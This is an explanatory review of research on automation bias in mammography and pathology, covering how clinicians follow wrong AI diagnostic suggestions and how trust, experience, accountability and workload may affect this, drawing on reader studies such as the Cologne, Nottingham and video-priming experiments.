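# Attitudes, accountability and workload in diagnostic errors made with AI advice

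## How AI advice enters a diagnosis and how its errors are counted

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans and other images, and pathologists from slides of tissue. Both now sometimes use AI software that analyses the same image and displays its own result. A correct result can help a clinician find a tumour they would have missed, but a wrong one can lead them into an error they would not have made alone. Researchers and professional societies have proposed four things that might change how often clinicians follow wrong advice: their attitude toward AI, how far they feel responsible or must answer to others for the diagnosis, burnout, and a high caseload. Experiments support some of these proposals, while others are only plausible.

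### What the clinician sees, and when

AI output usually comes as a label (a named disease or a category of suspicion), a score, a marked region on the image, or some mixture. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes one product that shows marks on mammograms (breast X-rays) together with a score from 0 to 100, and another that places each examination on a risk scale running up to 10. For pathologists reading digitised slides, the output may be an outlined area or a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells.

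Radiologists read images from the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS) at a workstation. AI results appear on the workstation as extra images or in a separate window, as *Bringing AI to the clinic* explains. In most installations, the radiologist cannot correct the AI result inside the PACS, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024).

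The timing of AI advice varies more than its format. With a "concurrent reader", the AI result is on the screen while the radiologist interprets the image. With a "second reader", the radiologist interprets the image first, then switches the AI on and may revise. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide from 2023, reports that developers had validated most commercial products for one of these two uses. In a review of AI for lung nodules on CT, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, concurrent use shortened reading and second-reader use lengthened it, though sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with second-reader use in the two studies that compared them. Only second-reader use produces an unaided reading, meaning an interpretation made without AI, that researchers can compare with the same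 clinician's final answer for the same image.

AI can also filter examinations before anyone reads them, which is known as triage. The mild version reorders the worklist so that radiologists reach urgent examinations sooner. Stronger versions determine how many people read an examination, or whether anyone does. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, every mammogram still had a human reader. One radiologist read those with AI scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI's marks were visible only for scores of 8 or higher, so a radiologist who knew this could take their absence as a sign of a lower score. In other programmes that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software cleared the lowest-risk examinations without a human reader. Missing a cancer that way is a serious failure, but it falls outside the question here because no clinician followed the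 AI's advice.

### Right calls, wrong calls and the BI-RADS scale

A false negative is a disease that the reader misses, and a false positive is a disease reported where there is none. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers call diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call healthy. Both figures are needed because disease is rare in screening. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence of breast cancer in European screening programmes at 0.5%, or about 50 cancers in 10,000 examinations. A reader who called every mammogram healthy would be right 99.5% of the time but would find no cancers.

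Radiologists usually report mammograms using the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which ties each conclusion to a probability of cancer. The values below come from *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026). The paper reports that categories 0 to 5 are unchanged in the newest edition, so experiments from before 2025 used the same scale.

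| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete; needs more images or earlier ones for comparison | None assigned |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious (subdivided into 4A, 4B and 4C) | Between 2% and 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Known cancer |

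A woman in category 2 returns to routine screening, one in category 3 has a repeat examination after six months, and one in category 4 needs a tissue sample. Radiologists may assign category 3 only after a full diagnostic work-up, never from the screening mammogram alone. Scoring readings as right or wrong requires dividing the categories into positive and negative. The Saudi screening programme in *Characteristics of Participants and Findings of the National Breast Cancer Early Detection*, for instance, counts categories 0, 4 and 5 as positive and categories 1 and 2 as negative. Under that rule, if AI advice moves a reader from 4 to 2 on a real cancer, the result is a false negative. A move from 2 to 3 is harder to score because the rule does not count category 3 as either positive or negative.

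### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. The term comes from studies of pilots in flight simulators, which divided the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues apply these categories to mammography in *Computer Aided Detection*. A reader makes an error of omission by missing a cancer because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman for further tests because the software marked something harmless.

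When software only places marks, errors of omission are false negatives and errors of commission are false positives. Many newer systems also output a verdict, so this match does not always hold. If the system labels a cancer "benign" and the radiologist drops a well-founded suspicion, the radiologist has followed a wrong verdict against the evidence. This is an error of commission as defined in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a summary of a European and North American statement, but the result is a missed cancer, which is a false negative.

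Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Under-reliance is often studied as "algorithm aversion". Brady and colleagues cite a study in which physicians rated the same information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when it seemed to come from an AI system than from a human expert. A clinician who trusts AI less may avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its correct advice.

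Over-reliance describes an outcome without identifying its cause. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI result may have reached the same wrong answer independently. A stricter measure counts overturned correct readings, in which a clinician judges the image correctly unaided, sees wrong AI advice, and changes to the wrong answer. Some authors call this an "accepted negative consultation". Measuring it requires a recorded first reading, which many studies lack.

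### How accuracy can rise while AI causes new errors

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on computer support for clinical decisions and observed that overall performance mostly improves while the new errors often go unrecognised. The two are compatible, and a short formula shows why. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived it for missed cancers on mammograms, but it holds for any kind of error:

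error with AI = (1 − e) × error when the AI is right + e × error when the AI is wrong

Here e is the AI's error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers err in 20% of cases unaided, in 10% when they see right advice and in 60% when they see wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, readers with AI err in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of cases, which is better than 20%. Each additional percentage point of AI error adds half a point to the readers' error rate. At e = 20%, readers err as often with AI as without it, and above that they err more often with it.

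(The break-even point equals the readers' unaided error rate only by accident of these numbers. If wrong advice misled readers in 40% of cases instead of 60%, the AI could err in a third of cases before it stopped helping.)

Counting patients makes the new errors visible. In 1,000 cases at e = 10%, the AI is right on 900, and readers make 90 errors on these instead of the 180 they would make alone. On the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, they make 60 errors instead of 20. The total falls from 200 to 150, which would reasonably count as a success in a study that reported only overall accuracy, but that result would not show the 40 additional errors on cases where the AI was wrong.

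That count of 40 assumes that the AI fails on cases of ordinary difficulty. If it fails mostly on images that people also misread, unaided readers would have missed many of them anyway, so the AI causes fewer of the errors, whereas it causes more if it fails on easy images. Strigini and colleagues stress that the average error rates of the human and the machine are not enough to predict how well the pair will perform, because much depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

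The same masking appears in real data. In a British trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed, 50 experienced readers judged 180 mammogram cases, 60 of them cancers, once with computer prompts and once without. The prompts had no statistically significant effect on sensitivity or specificity overall, but when the readings were split by whether the prompts were correct, correct prompts tended to help and incorrect ones to hinder. The reanalysis was exploratory, so it illustrates the masking well but is only moderate evidence for it. In pathology, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an AI assistant that improved readers' overall performance but led them to wrong answers on hard cases.

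*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the MASAI trial of 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 with standard double reading. This is strong evidence of a net gain in detection, but it does not show how many cancers radiologists overlooked because the AI score was low.

### Four factors, and a test for each

Attitude covers what clinicians expect of AI and how far they trust it. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, and accountability is having to explain and justify one's decision to others. Burnout is emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment at work. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Caseload is the number of examinations a clinician reads in a period. Time pressure is a limit on the time for one decision. It often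 comes from a heavy caseload, but an experimenter can impose it without one.

There is a plausible explanation for all four. People who trust a tool more tend to use it more, as Alberdi and colleagues report from research outside medicine. A clinician who shares a task with a machine may feel less personally responsible for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Brady and colleagues write that automation bias may grow when a radiologist is tired, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and time limits as conditions that make it more likely. However, fatigue is different from burnout, and a position paper can state that an effect exists without having measured it.

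In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with an AI dashboard and reminded some of them that they were responsible for the decision. The reminder did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. An earlier flight-simulator study had found that responsibility for accuracy did reduce automation bias, but neither experiment involved clinicians.

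To show that a factor matters, a study must find that the effect of wrong advice varies with that factor, either between clinicians or between conditions. In an invented example, rested readers err on 20% of a set of images unaided and on 60% with wrong advice, while exhausted readers err on 30% and 70%. Exhaustion raises errors in general, but wrong advice adds 40 percentage points in both groups, so these results don't link exhaustion to the effect of the AI's advice. If the exhausted readers had erred on 85% with wrong advice, the advice would have added 55 points for them and 40 for the rested readers, which would show a link. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and detecting one takes many more readings than detecting a plain difference in error rates.

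Where a study has no unaided readings, Strigini and colleagues suggest using the difference between readers' error rate when the software is wrong and their error rate when it is right. Researchers can compare this difference between groups, but with some caution, because a large difference may mean that the advice sways readers or only that hard images cause both readers and software to make errors. When the answer is a number rather than a yes or no, researchers can measure how far a reader moves toward the advice.

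A link that passes the test does not necessarily harm patients on balance. Suppose time pressure made readers follow all advice more closely, so that in the first example their error rate fell from 10% to 5% with right advice and rose from 60% to 70% with wrong advice. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, their total error rate would drop from 15% to 11.5%, even though they would be more prone to AI-induced error.

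Experimenters can randomly assign time limits or instructions about responsibility, but not burnout. Burned-out readers may therefore differ from their colleagues in experience, hospital or workload, and any of these could explain a difference in how they handle wrong advice.

### Why most experiments use simulated AI

In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same set of cases, and the researchers know the true diagnosis for each case. In most of the experiments on wrong advice, the experimenters write the advice themselves and present it as the output of a real AI system.

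Researchers have good reason to simulate AI advice, because real misses are rare in screening. Developers reported a sensitivity of up to 90% for the software in the British trial. At 90%, one cancer in ten gets no correct mark, so with a prevalence of 0.5%, a radiologist would meet such a miss about once in 2,000 screening mammograms. To study enough errors, researchers include far more cancers than practice has and make the advice wrong far more often. Simulation also lets them control for case difficulty by showing the same image with right advice to some readers and wrong advice to others.

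The British trial was less realistic than ordinary screening because a third of its cases were cancers, more than sixty times the usual share. Strigini and colleagues warn that such a mix may change how people read. Readers who expect disease look harder for it and may find an AI's alarm easier to believe. If only the mix of cases differed, one could correct for it by arithmetic. In an illustration by Strigini and colleagues, readers miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, and the estimate falls to 18.9% for a clinic where only a tenth are. This correction assumes that readers treat each kind of case the same way in the trial and the clinic, which is doubtful.

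Frequent wrong advice in an experiment could bias the results in either direction. Research cited by Alberdi and colleagues found that people's trust in a tool drops sharply once they notice its mistakes, so readers in an experiment may grow warier than they would be at work. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Laboratory sessions reproduce few of these conditions, so they may understate how often readers miss errors. They may also overstate it, because wrong answers harm no patient and participants often lack the earlier images, clinical history or nearby colleague that might have helped them catch the error. Advice invented for a study may also be wrong in ways that a real product's advice rarely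 is. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as hypothesis-generating signals, a grade below findings from randomised or prospective studies with a suitable comparison.

Absolute error rates from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to error rates in the clinic. A difference between two groups of readers who saw the same images with the same wrong advice is more likely to hold there, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. Even so, a time limit on a few dozen cases in a quiet room may not affect readers the way a full day's caseload does.

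## Mammogram readers given wrong AI suggestions

The evidence that wrong computer advice makes mammogram readers worse begins with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that only marks suspicious areas. The British trial of CAD included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how misses affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore built a set of 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers (67%, compared with about 30% in the trial), either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong place. The readers had all taken part in the trial, so the researchers tried to hide the higher miss rate by keeping the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what the readers had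 seen before.

Twenty readers judged these cases with the software's output and found on average only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned an unaided comparison, but because the cancers might just have been hard to see, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. Readers using the software found the cancers it left unmarked in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for readers without it.

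These cancers were hard for both groups, and the software's failure to mark them may have lowered the aided readers' detection rate by another 25 percentage points. The cause is uncertain because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The mix of professions probably does not explain the difference. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 aided readers but only 6 of the 19 unaided readers, which should, if anything, have favoured the aided group. Prior exposure is a more likely explanation, since every aided reader had already used the software on sets where it performed much better and may have continued to trust it. That would still be automation bias, but it would depend on the tool's earlier performance.

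### The Cologne experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong verdicts, not just wrong marks, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment led from Cologne. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. For each mammogram, the program showed a suggested category and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image) that readers could switch off.

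The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. It was correct for 28 of the next 40 and wrong for 12, and readers got no warning that the system had become less reliable. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

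| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced reader gave the correct category for two or three and the average very experienced reader for five or six. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the true category. Choosing "probably benign" for a benign finding was therefore an error, as was calling a cancer benign, so these figures don't show how often readers missed cancer.

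The differences in the last column also overstate the harm, because they combine what readers lost through wrong suggestions with what they gained through right ones. The experiment had no unaided readings to separate the two. If readers working alone would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly, for instance, then right suggestions added about 15 points for the inexperienced group and wrong ones removed about 45. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been somewhat harder than the other 28. Neither point is likely to account for all of a gap of nearly 60 points, but the harm from wrong suggestions is smaller than that gap by an unknown amount.

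Both inexperienced and experienced readers spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. This could be because they came to rely more on the system or because they got used to an unfamiliar program.

All 27 readers saw the same ten correct suggestions at the start, so the results do not show how much the effect depended on trust. Other researchers have since varied trust by priming radiologists to trust or distrust AI. Dratsch also proposed that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but the Cologne experiment did not test this. It is also uncertain whether the suggestions influenced readers because they came from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

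### What experience protected against

In Cologne, the three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. This difference could mean that experience makes readers more resistant to bad advice, or only that experienced readers are better at reading mammograms.

Without any suggestion, inexperienced readers might have rated half of the 12 mammograms correctly and very experienced readers three quarters. If wrong suggestions lowered both groups' accuracy by 30 percentage points, the groups would be equally susceptible but would end at 20% and 45%, almost exactly what Dratsch and colleagues observed. Correct suggestions could have hidden the difference in skill by raising everyone to about 80%. Only unaided readings of the same images could show whether the groups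 differed in susceptibility or just in skill.

When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow it. Their mean score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Experience therefore seems to have helped readers resist suggestions that would lead to a false alarm. This result doesn't establish that experience also helps when the suggested category is too low and a woman with cancer might go home without further tests. There were also only five very experienced readers, so one or two unusually sceptical people could have changed that group's average considerably.

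A newer experiment from Milan, led by Pesapane, found a smaller gap. The researchers altered some of the AI's results on breast images, and radiologists followed the altered results in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The least experienced group followed them 41.7% of the time and the most experienced group 30.0%. These percentages fit groups of 60 decisions each, which would make the difference seven decisions (25 against 18), and that could well be due to chance.

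When readers also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the overall rate fell to 17.8%, and the least experienced readers' rate fell to 20.0%. In the most experienced group, about one altered case in six still ended in a biased decision. Readers had already worked with the AI without heatmaps, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The Cologne program also displayed heatmaps, and its readers still followed wrong suggestions, so heatmaps are not a dependable safeguard.

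Years of experience are only a rough stand-in for skill, and there is some evidence that the most skilled readers have the most to lose. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the British trial. They scored each reader's unaided performance as follows:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

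The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means recalling healthy women as often as women with cancer and 1 means reading perfectly. Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 lower-scoring readers by an estimated 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. Prompts lowered the sensitivity of the top six readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

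This might happen because the software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly, and a wrong prompt can cause an error only if the reader would otherwise have been correct. Weaker readers would have missed many of these cancers anyway.

The finding needs replication, though. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 pairs of readings, so a loss of 14.5 points corresponds to about 13 pairs. The researchers also chose the cutoffs separating stronger from weaker readers, and easier from harder cancers, after seeing the results. Readers selected for a high unaided score will also have been partly lucky, so their scores would tend to fall in the second condition anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, because readers' scores did not correlate significantly with their unaided sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, so this is only weak evidence against the problem.

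### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided two weaknesses of the Cologne design by using a real commercial AI product, made by Lunit, and recording an unaided reading of every case. Their ten readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. In the first round, the readers examined 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with the AI's marks on the images. The software outlined any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

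The researchers knew the true diagnosis from pathology or from three years of follow-up, and they chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases, so it was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, or 47%.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The typical reader found ten of them alone but only five or six with AI. The unaided figure shows that most of these cancers were visible to an experienced reader, so there were many cancers that readers could find alone but miss with AI.

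But readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of these women unaided and five or six with AI. If readers had simply deferred to the marks, specificity should have dropped. In an experiment with chest X-rays, however, wrong AI results made false positives more common.

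Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false marks, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, infers that radiologists' scepticism toward such marks is reasonably well calibrated. That inference is generous, because the typical reader still recalled about 60% of these healthy women when using AI.

The improvement could also have come from readers taking the AI's advice rather than doubting it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the healthy cases, on which the AI had drawn three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall that turned out to be harmless, and with AI only two did. The low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been worried. Or some readers may have suspected a different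 area and dropped the suspicion when the AI did not mark it. In either case, following the AI would have helped because the woman was healthy.

### Less searching or a different verdict

The readers' eye movements may help explain why they missed cancers. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second unaided and 0.44 with AI. On the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the average fixation lasted 0.56 seconds unaided and 0.54 with AI. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for the false marks.) Gaze did not change measurably on cases where the AI was right.

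Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, interpret the lower fixation rate as "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the AI failed to highlight the right area. On this account, a reader who sees no mark assumes the image is probably normal and searches it less thoroughly.

Reading times also support this. The median was 25 seconds for cases without any visible mark and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. This is weaker evidence, however, because images with many marks probably contain more to look at and might take longer to read even with the software switched off.

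The differences in gaze are statistically significant but small. A fall from 0.47 to 0.44 is about 6%, or less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Detection of the same cancers fell by nearly half. The change in gaze seems unlikely to have caused that drop, unless the missing fixations would have landed on the cancer.

That is possible, since a single glance in the right place can decide a case, but an average over the whole image cannot show whether it happened. A reader may miss a cancer because they never look at it, or may look at it and judge it harmless because the AI did not mark it. Telling these apart would require data on how often readers looked at the cancers they missed.

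There is better evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 screening mammograms with and without another commercial product. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that their overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases, measured as the area under the curve, was 4% higher with AI, although sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. This shift in attention helps when the AI's marks are right, but a cancer that the AI misses lies in the part of the image that now gets less attention.

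Computer advice can also cause people to miss cancers without directing their attention to any part of the image. *The message matters* describes four experiments in which people searched unmarked mammograms for cancer, with written computer messages shown beside the images. In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the computer judged that a cancer was present or likely, and participants missed more cancers when no message appeared. In the other two, a message accompanied every image, and participants missed more cancers when it advised against recall. The effect was larger when every image had a message. Participants may have stopped searching sooner, or they may have demanded stronger evidence before reporting a cancer, which could happen without any change in how they searched.

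The timing of the advice gives some support to the search account. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched the image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers in total than participants who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. Marks that appear after a search can't impair it. But people may also be slower to abandon an answer once they have committed to it, so better searching may not explain the benefit. When the marks were correct, participants who saw them late missed more cancers, 11% against 6% for those who saw them from the start.

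Readers' own reports suggest that AI affects them both by directing their attention and through their trust in it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. For a similar share of changes, the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI. Self-reports are an imperfect guide to what drives a decision, but these fit poorly with the idea that AI affects readers only by directing their attention.

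Reduced search is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the Nottingham result, but the evidence for it is modest. The evidence that detection fell is much stronger.

### How much weight the Nottingham result can bear

All ten readers did the unaided round first and the AI round second, so any change in their behaviour between rounds, whatever its cause, appears in the results as an effect of AI. The most worrying possibility is that readers became less willing to recall women. Having seen many ambiguous images in the first round, they might have raised their threshold for recall in the second even without AI. They would then have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the combination Taib and colleagues observed on the cases where the AI was wrong.

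Readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, which counts against a general drift in how they worked, since drift should have affected the other cases too. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because having seen a mammogram six weeks earlier should not make its cancer harder to find. But unchanged gaze in the other cases does not prove that the threshold stayed the same, particularly as the set contained only six healthy cases that the AI left unmarked. Having a second group read the cases twice without AI would have settled the question, as would randomising the order of the rounds, which the British trial did.

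AI may itself make readers less willing to recall women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study that also used a set with far more cancers than usual, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut the mean reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. The mix of cases also matters. Even without AI, the study's radiologists had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than those who had originally screened the same women, the kind of shift Strigini and colleagues warned of. AI can reduce recalls more on such a set than in ordinary screening, where most readings already end without a recall.

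The sample was small, with ten readers judging 14 missed cancers using one product, and most of the readers had little previous practice with AI. The direction of the effect is still fairly secure, because the p-value for the fall in sensitivity was 0.002 and each reader served as their own comparison. The size of the effect is uncertain, since different cancers or readers could plausibly have produced a fall of 15 points or of 45.

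Even a 32-point fall in sensitivity when the AI is wrong would have a limited effect on a whole screening programme. If the AI missed one cancer in ten and readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on those, readers would miss 3.2 more cancers in every 100. A 3.6-point improvement on the other 90 would offset this. The completed MASAI trial suggests that the gains can exceed the losses. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. Overlooked tumours tend to show up as cancers found between screening rounds, and these were no more frequent with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with standard reading).

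Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set their thresholds to minimize missed cancers, since readers seem better at coping with false marks. They acknowledge a tradeoff, because a lower threshold puts more marks on the screen and readers took longer over images with many marks. The advice also assumes that readers would still cope well if there were more false marks, which the experiment did not test.

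Ordinary use might make readers less watchful than they were in Nottingham. In an editorial on the study, which Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to a well-performing system might overlook a decline after a software update. The Nottingham readers had too little practice with AI to have developed much of that trust, yet they still found far fewer of the cancers that the software missed. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

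## Radiologists primed to trust or distrust AI

Neither the Cologne nor the Nottingham experiment varied how much radiologists trusted the AI. A common hypothesis is that radiologists who think well of AI can rely on it too much, and those who distrust it can rely on it too little. Some scholars have proposed that a mixed attitude is best, because people who know both the strengths and the weaknesses of AI have reason to consider its suggestions and to check them.

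Attitude could affect only how willing readers are to follow any AI suggestion, right or wrong. A mixed attitude would be best only if it helped readers tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which is much harder.

### The video experiment

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI with short videos. They recruited 92 radiologists, two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist read 15 mammograms online and gave each breast a BI-RADS category, for 30 ratings per person and 2,760 in total.

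The researchers told the radiologists that a real AI would support them, but had written the suggestions themselves. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Four of the eight were too high and four were too low. A suggestion appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button, so the researchers could record who chose not to see it.

The radiologists were randomly assigned to seven groups in two studies. The first study varied how much explanation came with each AI suggestion. One group saw only the suggested category, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a chart of features such as the finding's shape and density.

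In the second study, all four groups had the heatmap and the chart. One group first watched a video of authorities on medical AI describing its effectiveness and potential, a second watched them describe its pitfalls and limitations, a third watched a video covering both sides, and the fourth watched no video.

The AI's suggestions had a large effect. Radiologists chose the correct category in 78% of ratings when the suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors.

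Radiologists erred in the same direction as the AI more often when its suggested category was too low (73% of the time) than when it was too high (58%). This fits the Nottingham result, where readers coped better with false marks than with missed cancers, but the comparison rests on only four suggestions that were too low and four that were too high.

### How readers reached right and wrong answers

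Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also traced the route to each rating, using the record of clicks. The table shows the main routes. The average time per mammogram was 79 seconds. (The published shares overlap slightly, and the table omits some rare routes, so they do not add up to 100%.)

| Final rating | What the radiologist did | Share of such ratings | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (64% of all ratings) | Saw a right suggestion and agreed | 76% | No clear pattern |
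| | Saw a wrong suggestion and overruled it | 13% | 89 seconds |
| | Did not open the suggestion | 15% | 63 seconds |
| Too high (20%) | Saw a suggestion that was too high and followed it | About a third | 113 seconds |
| | Saw a right suggestion and went higher | 46% | 95 seconds |
| | Did not open the suggestion | 17% | 59 seconds |
| Too low (16%) | Saw a suggestion that was too low and followed it | 54% | 75 seconds |
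| | Saw a right suggestion and went lower | 25% | 82 seconds |
| | Did not open the suggestion | 18% | 67 seconds |

Radiologists who followed a suggestion that was too high took longer than average, and even longer than those who overruled a wrong suggestion. This suggests that hurry is not why people follow wrong advice. They may have been searching the image for something to justify the high suggestion. But hard images take longer to read, and wrong advice is most persuasive on them, so the long times may only reflect difficulty.

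The video groups did differ on a few of these routes. Radiologists who had seen the positive video were the most likely to reach a correct answer by agreeing with a correct suggestion. They also made only 4% of the errors in which a reader answered lower than a correct suggestion, compared with about 14% if those errors had been split evenly among the seven groups. Both results would be expected if the video had made them more willing to follow the AI.

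The other groups fit the hypothesis less well. Radiologists who had seen the negative video made only 6% of the correct ratings reached without opening the AI's suggestion, though they should have been the most eager to work without it. The group that had seen the mixed video made 25% of these ratings and was also prominent among readers who rated too high without opening the suggestion. This group seems to have skipped the AI's advice unusually often, even though a mixed attitude was supposed to make people examine it critically.

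These patterns are weak evidence. With about 13 radiologists in each group, one or two people who rarely clicked the button could produce most of the difference. The researchers also looked for patterns across many routes and groups, and some would have appeared by chance.

### Whether the videos were too weak

The main result could mean that attitude does not matter much. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues lean toward a milder interpretation, that a general message about AI may have had little influence compared with the image, the heatmap and the suggestion in front of participants. Most participants (71%) had never used AI or CAD, but they knew how to read mammograms.

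The videos may also have failed to change anyone's attitude towards AI. They offered only a few minutes of expert opinion, and some radiologists may already have heard the same arguments. The analysis groups participants by the video they saw, not by attitudes measured afterwards.

Even if the videos did change attitudes, the experiment was probably too small to detect a ten-point difference in susceptibility to wrong advice. Each group had 13 radiologists who received eight wrong suggestions each, which gives about 100 ratings per group. If those ratings were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 12 percentage points. In practice it is wider, because ratings by the same person tend to be similar.

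Comparing total errors can also hide the effect of attitude, because a favourable attitude should help on right suggestions and hurt on wrong ones. For example, if the positive video raised accuracy from 78% to 82% on the 22 right suggestions and lowered it from 28% to 17% on the eight wrong ones, the group's overall accuracy would stay the same even though it had become much more prone to AI-induced error.

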